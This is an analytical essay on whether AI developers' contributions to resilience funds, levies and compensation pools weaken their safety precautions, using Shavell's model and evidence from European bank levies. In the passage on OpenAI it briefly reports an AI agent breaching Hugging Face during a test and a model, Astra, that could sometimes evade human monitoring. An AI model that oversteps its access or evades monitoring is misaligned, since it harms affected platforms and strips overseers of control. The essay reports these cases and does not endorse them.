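# Whether payments into resilience funds license greater risk-taking by AI developers

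## What the worry is and which payments it concerns

A resilience fund is a pool of money for preventing, withstanding or recovering from harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause or worsen. Such a fund might buy respirators and early-warning systems to protect against an engineered pandemic, or pay engineers to fix security flaws in a small water utility's software before attackers find them. The money can come from taxpayers, philanthropists or the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Asking those companies to contribute seems fair, since they profit from the technology that creates the need.

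The worry about asking developers to pay into resilience funds is that the payments could increase the harm the funds are meant to reduce. A developer that has paid may think it has met its responsibility and is entitled to take the risk. It may then leave the defences to whoever runs the fund and release its next model with less testing than it would otherwise have done.

How justified the worry is depends a good deal on the type of payment, because only some payments change what carelessness costs a developer.

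### Five kinds of payment

| Payment | When it falls due | What determines the amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gift | When the giver chooses | The giver's decision | Exists, with very large pledges |
| Flat levy | Regularly, before any harm | Size, sales or profits, but not safety | Enacted in New York to pay for oversight, not resilience; other versions proposed in Congress |
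| Risk-rated contribution | Regularly, before any harm | An estimate of the payer's own risk | Only an idea for AI developers |
| Bill for costs after the event | After harm | The public's costs and the payer's share in causing them | Proposed for AI; Vermont has a law of this type for climate damage |
| Compensation pool | Before or after harm, with victims drawing on the pool | The pool's rules | Only an idea for AI developers |

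So far the money has come as gifts. The largest pledges are from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026), the Foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025, without a time frame. That sum is split between two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for AI resilience. In March 2026 the Foundation added that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on health, jobs, resilience and community programmes, with some of this counting towards the $25 billion. *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, put the first resilience grants, then nearly final, at more than $130 million, or about half of one per cent of the $25 billion. The programme covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety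 of AI models themselves and the effects of AI on young people.

The grants come from the OpenAI Foundation rather than directly from the developer. The Foundation's board controls the company, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that the Foundation's stake in it was worth $130 billion. If the grants did weaken OpenAI's precautions, they would probably do so by influencing that board, which is responsible for both the grants and the company's conduct.

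Gifts can also take forms other than cash. When the British government put £100 million into a biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed as much as £200 million in credits and access to their models, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Credits for a firm's own product probably cost the firm less than their face value, so such a gift can earn more public goodwill than one would expect from what the firm gives up.

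Compulsory payments are scarcer, but New York has enacted one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's law on advanced AI, the financial regulator will charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm DWT's commentary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The charge looks like a flat levy, since nothing in the section lowers a firm's share if it becomes safer. But the money funds an oversight office rather than resilience measures such as vaccines or software patches.

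Members of Congress have proposed much larger levies, mainly for the benefit of workers. One House bill would tax either the value of the tokens (small units of data) that a company's models process or its revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2% and 3%, rising with national unemployment. Doubling its safety testing would not change what a developer owed, but a recession would increase it even if the developer had done nothing wrong. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced on 24 September 2026, would tax digital advertising, AI usage and "excess profits" to supply an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported the next day that the bill had no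 co-sponsors. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the government half of each large AI company. All of these levies are flat in the relevant sense, because none depends on how dangerous the payer is.

The bills that do address danger use other measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals on the most capable models. It describes compulsory evaluations, powers to block a release and, in the draft SAFE AI Act, liability for developers, but mentions no levy. Half of the framework for governments that Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026) concerns duties on developers. The other half calls for resilience spending on respirator stockpiles, systems for spotting unfamiliar pathogens, engineers for under-resourced utilities and hospitals, and a programme to replace obsolete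 systems in critical infrastructure. The framework names no levy on developers to fund this spending, and its "common industry fund" would pay the outside evaluators who check developers' work. A compulsory resilience levy, the payment that the worry seems to fit best, therefore still looks hypothetical, at least in the United States.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes billing AI developers after harm occurs. His *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) takes as its model Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which charges companies responsible for more than about a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions a proportional share of the state's climate costs, whether or not they broke any rule at the time. Frazier imagines that cyberattacks rise over five years and that investigators can trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI. The developers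 of the models would then have to repay part of the public money spent on recovery. A developer that foresaw such a bill might hold back a model likely to help attackers, which is the result Frazier wants.

The proposal's deterrent effect depends on how the state divides the bill. Frazier concedes that fair and accurate apportionment is "a big if", but suggests that it may be easier than some think because a few firms dominate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2024, and some of those had over 100 million monthly users. But if the state divided the bill by number of models or users, it would be charging firms for their size. The most careful of the four could then owe as much as the least careful, which would weaken the deterrent that sets the proposal apart from a flat levy.

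Risk-rated contributions and compensation pools already exist outside AI. A motorist's insurance premium goes up after a crash, and many countries keep a pool for people injured by uninsured drivers. The two can overlap, since a pool may charge riskier members more. A compensation pool differs in purpose from a fund that builds defences, because it pays victims whom the developer might otherwise have had to pay.

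### Care, activity and who bears the loss

Two terms from the economics of accidents, care and activity level, help distinguish these payments. Care means the precautions a firm takes in each release or use of a system. A driver who slows down outside a school is taking care, and so is a developer that tests whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Activity level means how much of the risky activity the firm does, however carefully it does it. Someone who drives 20,000 miles a year is more likely to hit a pedestrian than an equally careful driver who covers 5,000. A developer's activity level is the number of models it releases and the amount of work people hand over to them.

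Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a kitchen has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would do $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $200 a year, and a device that halves the chance of fire is worth up to $100 a year. With AI, the probability may be very small and the loss very large. Under New York's law, as DWT summarises it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion of damage or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $1 million a year, even though most years will pass without any loss.

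Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A dog owner who would have to pay the medical bills if the dog bit a neighbour has a reason to mend the fence.

Moral hazard is the weakening of care when someone else bears part of the loss. A traveller who has bought the full damage waiver on a hire car squeezes it into tighter parking spaces. The traveller need not be dishonest, or even notice the change, since scratches no longer cost them anything. The waiver causes this change, not the fee. If the traveller had given the same sum to a road safety charity, scratches would have cost them as much as before. A developer's payment towards air filters in hospitals resembles the donation, at least financially, while a payment into a pool that settles claims against the developer resembles the waiver.

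### Three meanings of "license"

In one sense, a payment licenses risk-taking if it gives legal permission, as a fishing permit does. New York's law comes close to this, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without having a current disclosure statement on file and "paying the required share". But the payment is a condition of doing business, and nothing in the section releases a developer that has paid from its other duties or from liability. Anthropic likewise proposes that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself confer immunity. A levy would carry such a release only if a legislature chose to include one.

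Moral permission works through conscience and reputation, without changing the law or the price of precautions. A household that pays to offset the emissions from one flight may feel better about booking another, although the offset does not reduce the second flight's emissions. In a company that has given a large sum to biosecurity, people who argue for delaying a release might find that their colleagues listen less. Regulators and journalists might also be more lenient with the company.

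When a payment, or what comes with it, reduces what a firm gains by being careful, a firm concerned only with money would take less care, even if its executives felt as obliged to be careful as before. Moral hazard is the standard case of this weaker incentive. A statute can protect the financial incentive by preserving liability, but it cannot stop an executive from feeling that the company has done its part.

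### A comparison with the same firm

The term licensing effect covers the result, whichever of these produces it: an increase in risk-taking caused by having paid, compared with what the same firm would have done without the payment. If expected harm serves as the measure of risk-taking, then

licensing effect = expected harm if the firm pays − expected harm if the same firm does not pay.

A positive figure means that the payment licensed risk, zero means that it made no difference, and a negative figure means that the firm became more careful. A firm whose expected harm is $10 million a year after paying, and would have been the same without the payment, is dangerous but shows no licensing effect. If another firm's expected harm is $3 million a year and would have been $2 million without the payment, the licensing effect is $1 million a year, even though this firm looks much safer than the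 first.

A firm that pays into a resilience fund and also acts recklessly is therefore not proof that paying causes recklessness. OpenAI's case illustrates this. In July 2026 one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached the platform Hugging Face during a test. In early September the company committed $1 billion to cyber defence for operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), which also reported the launch of Astra, a more advanced model that could sometimes evade human monitoring. Because the breach came first, the commitment cannot have caused it unless OpenAI was already counting on paying its way out of trouble. The scrutiny that followed the breach may well have prompted the commitment. The commitment increased the risk from Astra only if OpenAI would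 otherwise have held the model back or guarded it better, which nobody outside the company can observe.

Comparing firms is not much more reliable. Gifts would look harmful if the developers with the worst conduct gave the most, and beneficial if those that care most about safety did. A legal threshold sometimes helps, because it makes similar firms pay different amounts. New York's $500 million threshold would offer only a weak test from 2027, because very few companies train models of the required size. Those above the threshold must also publish safety frameworks and report on the risks of their internal use of models, so any change in their conduct could come from those duties instead of the charge.

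A payment into a resilience fund licenses risk only if it displaces something that rewarded safety, making the developer more careless than it would otherwise have been. If the developer stays exactly as careless, the payment has failed to reward safety but has not licensed risk. Payment might license risk in four ways. The levy may not depend on safety, so that a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size owe the same amount. The fund may cover losses that the developer would otherwise have borne. Harm may come to be seen as a cost the firm has already covered rather than a wrong it ought to prevent. And if the fund succeeds in building better defences, a release that would have seemed too dangerous without them may seem acceptable.

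## What a levy does when it ignores safety

A flat levy gives developers no reason to be careful, but that alone does not make them less careful. Similarly, a television licence fee does not reward safe driving, yet nobody expects people to drive faster after paying it. Economists have used the theory of corrective taxes, which are meant to make people take account of the harm they do to others, to work out fairly precisely what a flat levy changes and what it does not.

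### Shavell's model

Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, compares taxes with liability in two versions of a simple model. In the first version, firms differ in how dangerous they are and can do nothing about it. An oil tanker with a weak hull that sails past fishing grounds is a bigger danger than a sturdy one on an empty coast. Each firm chooses only its activity level, x, which could be the tons of oil it ships or the number of AI models it releases. The activity brings the firm a benefit b(x), and each unit causes expected harm y, so society as a whole gains b(x) − xy. The gain is greatest when the benefit of one more unit, written b′(x), has fallen to the harm that the unit does:

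b′(x) = y.

Shavell assumes that the government cannot observe a firm's dangerousness, y, and must charge every firm the same tax, t, on each unit. Each firm then keeps b(x) − tx and expands until b′(x) = t, regardless of how dangerous it is. According to Shavell's Proposition 1, the best such tax equals the average expected harm per unit across all firms, but even then safer firms do too little and more dangerous ones do too much.

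Suppose each release by one developer causes $5 million of expected harm, and each release by another causes $35 million. The best uniform levy is the average, $20 million per release. It stops the first developer from making a release worth $12 million to it, although that release would have done more good than harm. The second developer still makes a release worth $30 million to it, although the expected harm is greater. Ignoring safety causes both losses, but the levy doesn't make either developer's releases more dangerous, and both developers probably make fewer of them.

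The error matters more when firms differ more. Shavell suggests that taxes suit oil tankers and cranes badly but may suit air pollution, because a ton of a given pollutant does much the same harm whoever emits it. Computing power seems closer to the tankers, because a developer can use the same amount of it to train a model that forecasts the weather or one that finds security flaws in other people's software.

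In the second version of the model, all firms are alike but can choose how much care to take. Shavell writes e for the amount a firm spends on care for each unit of activity, and y(e) for the expected harm per unit, which falls as care rises, though each extra dollar of care prevents less harm than the one before. Each unit now costs society y(e) + e, the harm plus the precautions. That total is lowest when

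y′(e) = −1,

which means that the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A firm that pays a tax on its activity, and faces no other consequence for the harm it does, chooses x and e to maximise

b(x) − (t + e)x.

If a levy ignores safety, a dollar spent on care lowers the firm's profit by a dollar and doesn't reduce its tax bill, so the firm spends nothing on care (Proposition 5). The best tax in this case is y(0), the harm that a unit does when nobody takes any care. Under this tax, shipping companies make the right number of voyages for tankers with untrained crews, but they still have no reason to train the crews.

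One remedy is to base the tax on care as well, but Shavell gives two reasons why a government might be unable to do so. Care may be expensive to verify, or firms may choose how much care to take after the government has set the tax. Shavell's examples of care are training a tanker's crew, hiring a pilot boat and installing sonar. A regulator could easily count an AI developer's safety staff, but it would struggle to establish whether managers listened to them before a launch.

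The firm in Proposition 5's model would take no care even without the tax. With t set to zero, its profit is b(x) − ex, and spending on care still only reduces it. The proposition therefore shows that a flat levy gives the firm no reason to take care, but not that the levy causes carelessness.

The result is different if something else already rewards care. Say that the firm expects to bear a fraction p of the harm it causes, because some of its victims will sue. Each unit of activity then costs the firm

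t + p·y(e) + e.

Only the second and third terms change when the firm takes more care. The firm therefore spends on care until p·y′(e) = −1, an equation that does not include the tax. According to Shavell's Proposition 6, a firm that faces liability but no tax takes some care, but less than the ideal, because it bears only part of the harm. Adding a flat tax does not change that level of care, as Shavell's analysis of liability and taxation together confirms. A levy can lower care only if it displaces some of the existing reward for care or makes care more expensive.

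### A release with a one in ten chance of disaster

An example with numbers makes this easier to check. A developer is about to release a model that could cause $1 billion of harm. If the developer takes no precautions, the chance of this is 10%. If it spends e million dollars on care, the chance is 10%/(1 + e), so the first million halves it and four million brings it down to 2%. In millions of dollars, expected harm is

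y(e) = 100/(1 + e).

The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, and real precautions are unlikely to be so cheap or so predictable. If the developer spends e million dollars on care, the expected harm is 100/(1 + e) million dollars. The best level of care minimizes the total, 100/(1 + e) + e. One more dollar of care prevents 100/(1 + e)² dollars of expected harm, which equals one dollar when 1 + e is 10. The developer should therefore spend $9 million.

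Suppose, however, that the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of any harm, because many victims could not trace their losses to the model. The last two columns of the table show the developer's cost for the release, first without a levy and then with a flat levy of $15 million per release. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Care | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Expected harm plus care | Developer's cost, no levy | Developer's cost, $15m levy |
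|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 51 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 20 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| 9 | 1% | 10 | 19 | 11.5 | 26.5 |
| 19 | 0.5% | 5 | 24 | 20.25 | 35.25 |

Without the levy, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend $4 million on care, which leaves expected harm of $20 million, twice what it should be. The levy adds $15 million to every row, so spending $4 million is still cheapest and the developer is as careless as before. The levy therefore has no licensing effect on a single release that would go ahead with or without it.

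If the developer expects to bear none of the harm, its only costs are what it spends on care, plus $15 million if there is a levy. So it spends nothing on care, and expected harm is $100 million with or without the levy.

The levy does change how many releases are worth making. Without it, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm would make any release worth more than $9 million to it. With the levy, the threshold rises to $24 million. The developer would no longer make a release worth $15 million, which would avoid $20 million of expected harm. The new threshold equals the expected harm plus the cost of care, because the levy matches the three-quarters of the harm that the developer does not bear. A levy of this size therefore stops only the releases that would do more harm than good, and it stops all of them. A developer with several releases in preparation would cause less expected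 harm after paying than before, whereas licensing would increase it.

All this depends on charging for each release. If the developer owed a fixed sum every year, an extra release would not increase the levy, which would reduce activity only by driving some firms out of the business. A high charge per release also cannot make up for missing care. In the case without liability, Shavell's best tax would be $100 million, the expected harm of a release made with no care. Developers would then abandon every release worth less than $100 million to them, and each remaining release would carry a 10% chance of disaster. If developers instead spent $9 million on care for each release, the chance of disaster would fall to 1%, and any release worth more than $19 million would be worth making.

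### When a flat levy can still reduce care

The result holds only if the levy doesn't affect the developer's decision in other ways. For example, the developer must be able to afford both the levy and its precautions. If it has $17 million to spend and cannot borrow, a $15 million levy leaves $2 million for precautions, and expected harm rises from $20 million to about $33 million. A company with tens of billions in revenue is very unlikely to run short like this, but the effect could be the same if its finance department took the levy out of the safety team's budget.

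A levy can also reduce what the developer has to lose. One reason to avoid a disaster is that it might close the company and end its future profits, and an annual levy takes some of those profits away. Suppose that the quarter of the harm that the developer expects to bear, $250 million, consists entirely of profits it would lose by closing. If its future levy payments are worth $90 million in today's money, it has only $160 million left to protect. It then spends $3 million on care instead of $4 million, and expected harm rises to $25 million. Any other tax on profits would have the same kind of effect, which is large here only because the levy takes more than a third of what the company is worth.

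Hungary may offer a real example. In 2010 its government began to charge banks a percentage of the assets they had held in 2009, so nothing a bank did afterwards could change its bill. *Effect of introduction of German and Hungarian bank levies on banks' risk-taking* (Puławska, 2023) studied 47 Hungarian banks between 2005 and 2015 and found that after the levy they set aside more money for loans that might go bad. The proposed explanation is that banks that could not pass the levy on to their customers tried to earn the money back by lending to riskier borrowers. If so, a levy unconnected to the banks' conduct led them to take more risk.

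Hungary's bank levy suggests that flat levies might increase risk-taking, but it is weak evidence that they generally do. The levy applied to every bank in the country, leaving no untaxed banks for comparison, and the recession that preceded it could have turned loans bad for years. The effect was also strongest among commercial banks with assets below 50 billion forints (about €185 million), which paid 0.15% while larger banks paid 0.53%. The larger banks should have been under more pressure to earn the money back, unless small banks found it much harder to raise their prices.

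### What European banks did

Most of the levies that European countries imposed on banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 took account of one source of danger and ignored another, so they were not flat in this sense. That omission creates another way for a levy to increase risk. These levies are also a fairly close precedent for a resilience levy. In Germany, for example, the money went into a fund for dealing with bank failures, so the industry was paying for them in advance.

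A bank can be risky in two ways. Funding risk comes from relying heavily on borrowed money, so that a small fall in the value of the bank's loans can wipe out its equity, the money its owners have put in. More equity protects against this. Portfolio risk comes from lending to people who may not repay, or buying investments that may lose value. Most of the levies were a small percentage of the bank's borrowing, usually 0.1% a year or less, with exemptions for some funds, such as insured deposits. They made funding risk more expensive but did nothing about portfolio risk.

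*Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) examined how banks responded to levies, using the accounts of 2,754 banks in 27 European Union countries from 2004 to 2012. Fourteen of the countries introduced a levy in that period and thirteen did not. Rates varied between countries, and in some countries they also rose with a bank's size or changed from year to year. The researchers could therefore test whether banks that became subject to a levy changed more than banks of similar size that were not subject to one. They left out France, Hungary and Slovenia, which had based their levies on something other than borrowing.

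Banks subject to a levy raised their equity by about 1.3 percentage points of total assets, an increase of roughly 14%. They also moved into riskier assets. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, which is low for a safe government bond and higher for a business loan, and the banks' average weight rose by about 4 percentage points. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which reflects both funding and asset risk, rose by about 0.9 percentage points. By this measure the banks became safer overall, but their riskier assets cancelled about half of the improvement from the extra equity.

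The sample's averages show how this works. If we treat equity as the capital that regulators count, a bank with €9 of equity for every €100 of assets and an average risk weight of 64% has a capital ratio of 9/64, or about 14.1%. If equity rises to €10.30 and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 16.1%. If the average risk weight also rises to 68%, the ratio reaches only 15.1%, so about half of the gain is lost.

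The banks were responding to capital requirements as well as to the levy. The international Basel rules require a minimum amount of capital for each euro of risk-weighted assets, and banks that fall below it face penalties such as limits on dividends and bonuses. A bank that borrows less because of the levy moves further above the minimum, so it can buy riskier assets, which usually pay more, with less danger of breaking the rule. In Devereux and colleagues' theoretical model, banks normally use only part of this extra room. They use all of it if their lenders are certain that the government would rescue them, because those lenders have no reason to charge a riskier bank more.

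The effect also varied with how well capitalised the banks were. Among banks that began with capital ratios below the median, overall risk did not change in the main comparison, and most of the evidence for any improvement disappeared when the researchers added further controls. These banks also wrote off more bad loans after the levies, while better-capitalised banks did not. They were on average about twelve times as large as the better-capitalised banks, so the levies did least to reduce risk at the banks whose failure would have done the most damage. However, share prices became steadier in both groups, which suggests some reduction in risk even among the weaker banks.

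The evidence that banks moved into riskier assets is stronger than the evidence that they became safer overall. When Devereux and colleagues compared banks only with others in the same part of Europe, to allow for the debt crisis in the south, the riskier assets almost exactly offset the improvement in funding. The 2015 version still described the levies as successful in reducing the risk of the average bank. The summary of the published version, Devereux, Johannesen and Vella's *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (2019), is more cautious and refers to "any reduction in total risk".

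Other researchers have found the same shift but are more optimistic about overall risk. Bellucci, Fatica and colleagues (2023) found that banks responded to the levies by increasing their equity, at least for a while, and by holding riskier assets. In their simulation of bank losses, the two changes together reduced risk across the banking sector. Célérier, Kick and Ongena (2018), in *Taxing Bank Leverage*, studied levies in several European countries together with a Belgian tax reform that made equity cheaper. The banks' regulatory capital ratios did not change, as one would expect if they had used all the room created by the extra equity to take more risk, but two broader measures of risk improved.

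Célérier and colleagues attribute the difference to regulators' risk weights, which are only rough estimates. A business loan can have a high weight relative to its real risk, while bonds from a financially troubled government may have a weight of zero. A bank that moves from bonds to business loans will then look riskier than it has become. This probably explains only part of the shift, because Devereux and colleagues also found that banks under a levy wrote off more loans, and write-offs are actual losses that don't depend on the weights. Puławska, however, found that credit risk fell at German banks after Germany taxed their liabilities. The studies agree more about funding than about assets. On balance, they suggest that the levies made banks somewhat safer, though by less than the change in borrowing alone would imply.

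Banks respond to what a levy is charged on. Bremus, Schmidt and Tonzer, in *How effective are bank levies in reducing leverage given the debt bias*, looked at around 3,000 banks between 2006 and 2014. Reliance on debt fell only in countries that taxed wholesale funding, which is borrowing other than customers' deposits. In the others, the levy mainly raised money for the fund. Even a levy on wholesale funding had no significant effect in countries with very high corporate taxes, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, which made borrowing attractive again. Using data going back to 1870, de Vries and Ward (2026), in *The bank leverage response to tax shield changes*, estimate that each one-point increase in this tax advantage lowers banks' capital ratios by 0.25 to 0.8 points.

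The evidence on whether a levy reduces activity is more mixed than Shavell's model might suggest. Devereux and colleagues found no sign that the banks lent less, whereas Borsuk, Saunders and colleagues, in *The macroeconomic costs of the bank tax*, found that a new bank levy hurt the wider economy through its effect on lending. A bank can respond to a levy on borrowing by replacing debt with equity and lending as much as before, which may be why the effect on lending is hard to find in some countries.

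### A levy on computing or revenue

No one has yet observed how AI developers respond to a levy, so the equivalent shift in risk has to be inferred from the bank evidence and from how developers operate. Devereux and colleagues expect risk to shift wherever taxes and regulations target mismatched dimensions of it. Computing power and revenue are both poor measures of how dangerous an AI system is.

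Under a levy on the computing used to train models, a developer could reduce its bill by training a smaller model and making up the lost ability in other ways, such as running the model for longer on each problem or giving it more tools. An agent that can send emails, spend money and change files may be more dangerous than a larger model that can only answer questions. The developer would owe less, as the banks did when they borrowed less, but the risk could be as high as before. A levy on tokens, like the one proposed in the House of Representatives, would reverse the incentive because it would charge for the longer running time but not for training.

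The banks shifted risk partly because the Basel rules gave them a limit to stay within. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's own safety framework, which sets out how much risk it will accept before it delays a release or adds safeguards. If a smaller model scored well below the limit, managers might decide they needed less monitoring. Developers already close to their limits would have the most use for the extra room, as the weakly capitalised banks did. But these frameworks rely a good deal on judgement and have nothing as exact as a capital ratio, so a developer is less likely than a bank to trade one risk precisely against another. A developer could also rewrite its framework, whether or not it paid a levy.

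Legal thresholds could add to the shift. A newcomer that trained smaller models to save on a computing levy might stay below the threshold in New York's law and so avoid having to publish a safety framework. The largest developers have already passed the threshold, so this would not affect them.

Unlike the bank levies, a levy on computing could also make safety work more expensive, because developers use computing to run new models through thousands of tests and use other models to monitor them. In the example of the $1 billion harm, suppose that all of the developer's care consists of computing and that the levy raises the price of computing by 2%, the lower of the two starting rates in the House bill. The developer, which bears a quarter of the harm, would then minimise 25/(1 + e) + 1.02e. It would buy slightly less care, and expected harm would rise from $20 million to about $20.2 million.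 This is a licensing effect, but a very small one, and the rate would have to reach 44% for expected harm to rise to $24 million. Exempting tests and monitoring would avoid even this small effect, but it would give developers a reason to describe ordinary work as testing.

A levy on revenue can have the opposite effect on some precautions. A developer loses sales when it delays a release or refuses to sell to certain customers. A 3% levy on revenue reduces the cost of those lost sales by 3%, because the developer would have kept only 97 cents of each dollar. If all the care in the example took this form, expected harm would fall slightly, from $20 million to about $19.7 million. The levy would not change the cost of precautions that don't reduce sales, such as hiring more testers.

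A levy on revenue also doesn't cover some of the most dangerous things a developer can do with a model. A company earns no sales revenue from a powerful model that it uses only inside its own laboratories. It also earns none from a model that it lets anyone download for free, and it cannot undo that release if the model turns out to be dangerous. The levy therefore makes both choices slightly more attractive relative to selling supervised access. A 3% levy would rarely change a company's decision, but a higher rate would have more influence.

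A government worried about such shifts could base its resilience-fund levy on something developers can no longer change. Austria did so with its banks, perhaps by accident. Parliament passed the levy near the end of 2010 and based the next three years' payments on each bank's 2010 balance sheet, so Devereux and colleagues treated Austrian banks as if they faced no levy. A charge on AI developers' revenue from a year that has already ended would likewise leave them nothing to rearrange. But if the government repeated the charge every year with a new base, developers would soon learn to plan for the next one.

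## When the fund pays losses the developer would have borne

A fund that pays some of a firm's damages reduces how much of the harm the firm expects to bear. Some precautions then stop being worth their cost to the firm, although they prevent as much harm as before. This would happen even if membership were free. A flat levy by itself does not change how much care the firm takes, because the firm still expects to bear the same share of the harm.

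### A pool that pays three quarters of the damages

The developer in the earlier example expects to pay for a quarter of a possible $1 billion harm, or $250 million, so it spends $4 million on care and leaves expected harm of $20 million. Suppose the government now sets up a compensation pool that reimburses three quarters of any damages the developer has to pay. A disaster would then cost the developer only $62.5 million, a sixteenth of the harm, and it chooses care to minimise

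6.25/(1 + e) + e.

The minimum is at (1 + e)² = 6.25, so the developer spends $1.5 million on care instead of $4 million. The chance of disaster rises from 2% to 4%, and expected harm doubles from $20 million to $40 million. The developer saves $2.5 million on care, while its own expected damages payments rise by only $1.25 million. The other $18.75 million of extra expected harm falls on the pool and on victims who cannot recover their losses. If the pool reimbursed everything, the developer would spend nothing on care and expected harm would be $100 million.

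The developer's contribution does not affect that calculation, provided it stays the same whatever the developer spends on care. It does affect how many releases the developer makes. If the developer pays the pool a fixed sum each year, the cost of one more release falls from $9 million to $4 million, so it makes more releases, and each is twice as dangerous. If it pays for each release, the pool has to charge $7.5 million per release to break even. A release then costs the developer $11.5 million in all, more than without the pool, so it makes fewer of them. But it still spends only $1.5 million on care for each one, since being more careful would not lower the charge. A pool that based its charge on the developer's record before joining would collect only half of what it needed.

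A resilience fund that buys defences doesn't weaken the developer's incentive to take care, because it pays none of the developer's damages. If the fund gives a hospital new air filters, the developer still owes whatever it would have owed for the infections that get through. Spending on recovery may weaken that incentive, depending on whether the developer still has to pay. Suppose the fund pays $10 million to restore a hospital's records after a cyberattack for which a developer is liable. If the hospital can still claim the money from the developer, or the fund can claim it in the hospital's place, the developer's incentive is unchanged. If neither can, the fund has covered a loss the developer would have borne, even if its founders only meant to get hospitals working again.

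### Losses beyond the developer's means

The effect of a pool also depends on why the developer bears only a quarter of the harm. Suppose every victim could prove their case and the developer owed the full $1 billion, but it had only $250 million. It would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages, and the part it could not pay would not deter it. A disaster would again cost it $250 million, and it would again spend $4 million on care.

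A pool that pays the victims the missing $750 million doesn't change this decision. The developer still loses everything it has if the disaster happens, so it still spends $4 million. The victims are much better off, and the developer is as careful as before, because the $750 million never gave it a reason to be careful.

The table compares the arrangements, in millions of dollars. In every row the developer would lose $250 million without help.

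| Arrangement | Developer's expected loss if the harm happens | Care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 250 | 4 | 20 |
| Fund that only buys defences, before counting what they prevent | 250 | 4 | 20 |
| Pool that pays only what the developer cannot | 250 | 4 | 20 |
| Even chance that the government saves the developer's assets | 125 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Pool that pays three quarters of the developer's own loss | 62.5 | 1.5 | 40 |
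| Pool that pays the developer's whole loss | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If a pool is meant to cover losses the developer can't pay, its threshold needs to rise with the developer's assets. Suppose those assets grow to $640 million. If all of them are at risk, the developer will spend $7 million on care, and expected harm will fall to $12.5 million. But if the pool still pays everything above $250 million, it protects the assets beyond that amount, so the developer will keep spending $4 million and expected harm will stay at $20 million.

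Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, for large companies, the judgment-proof problem matters only in very large disasters. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. OpenAI, in which the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025, could probably raise enough to pay for another NotPetya but not for a pandemic. Even that may overestimate what it could pay, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which a disaster could destroy before any court awarded damages. Still, a pool that began to pay at $1 billion would cover losses the largest developers could have paid themselves, while one that began at several hundred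 billion would cover few such losses.

Developers already face the losses in between. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI risks, reports that insurers have been reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits facing OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company can buy enough cover. The developers therefore seem to bear much of this risk themselves. If a pool took over that risk, they would have one less real reason to be careful.

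According to Trout's 2025 review, studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. The review also describes an opposing effect. A company that would lose all its money in a disaster effectively pays less than a dollar for each dollar it spends on precautions, because it would have lost that dollar anyway if the disaster happened. But the discount is only as large as the chance of disaster, so at a 2% chance, a dollar of precautions effectively costs 98 cents, which is unlikely to change the company's behavior much. This opposing effect also applies only to precautions that make a disaster less likely, not to those that limit the damage.

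A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. If there is an even chance that a rescue would save its assets, the developer in the example cuts care to about $2.5 million, and expected harm rises to about $28 million. This is a licensing effect only if the developer's payments make a rescue more likely. They might, because a government that relied on a few companies to finance its biological defences would be reluctant to let one fail. But a well-financed pool could also make a rescue less likely, because the government could compensate the victims without saving the company. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, insurers that had lost $32.5 billion stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover. Trout notes that the government provided subsidised insurance because construction and aviation were coming to a halt. A pool set up in advance might have reduced the need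 to improvise.

### The AI guarantee schemes

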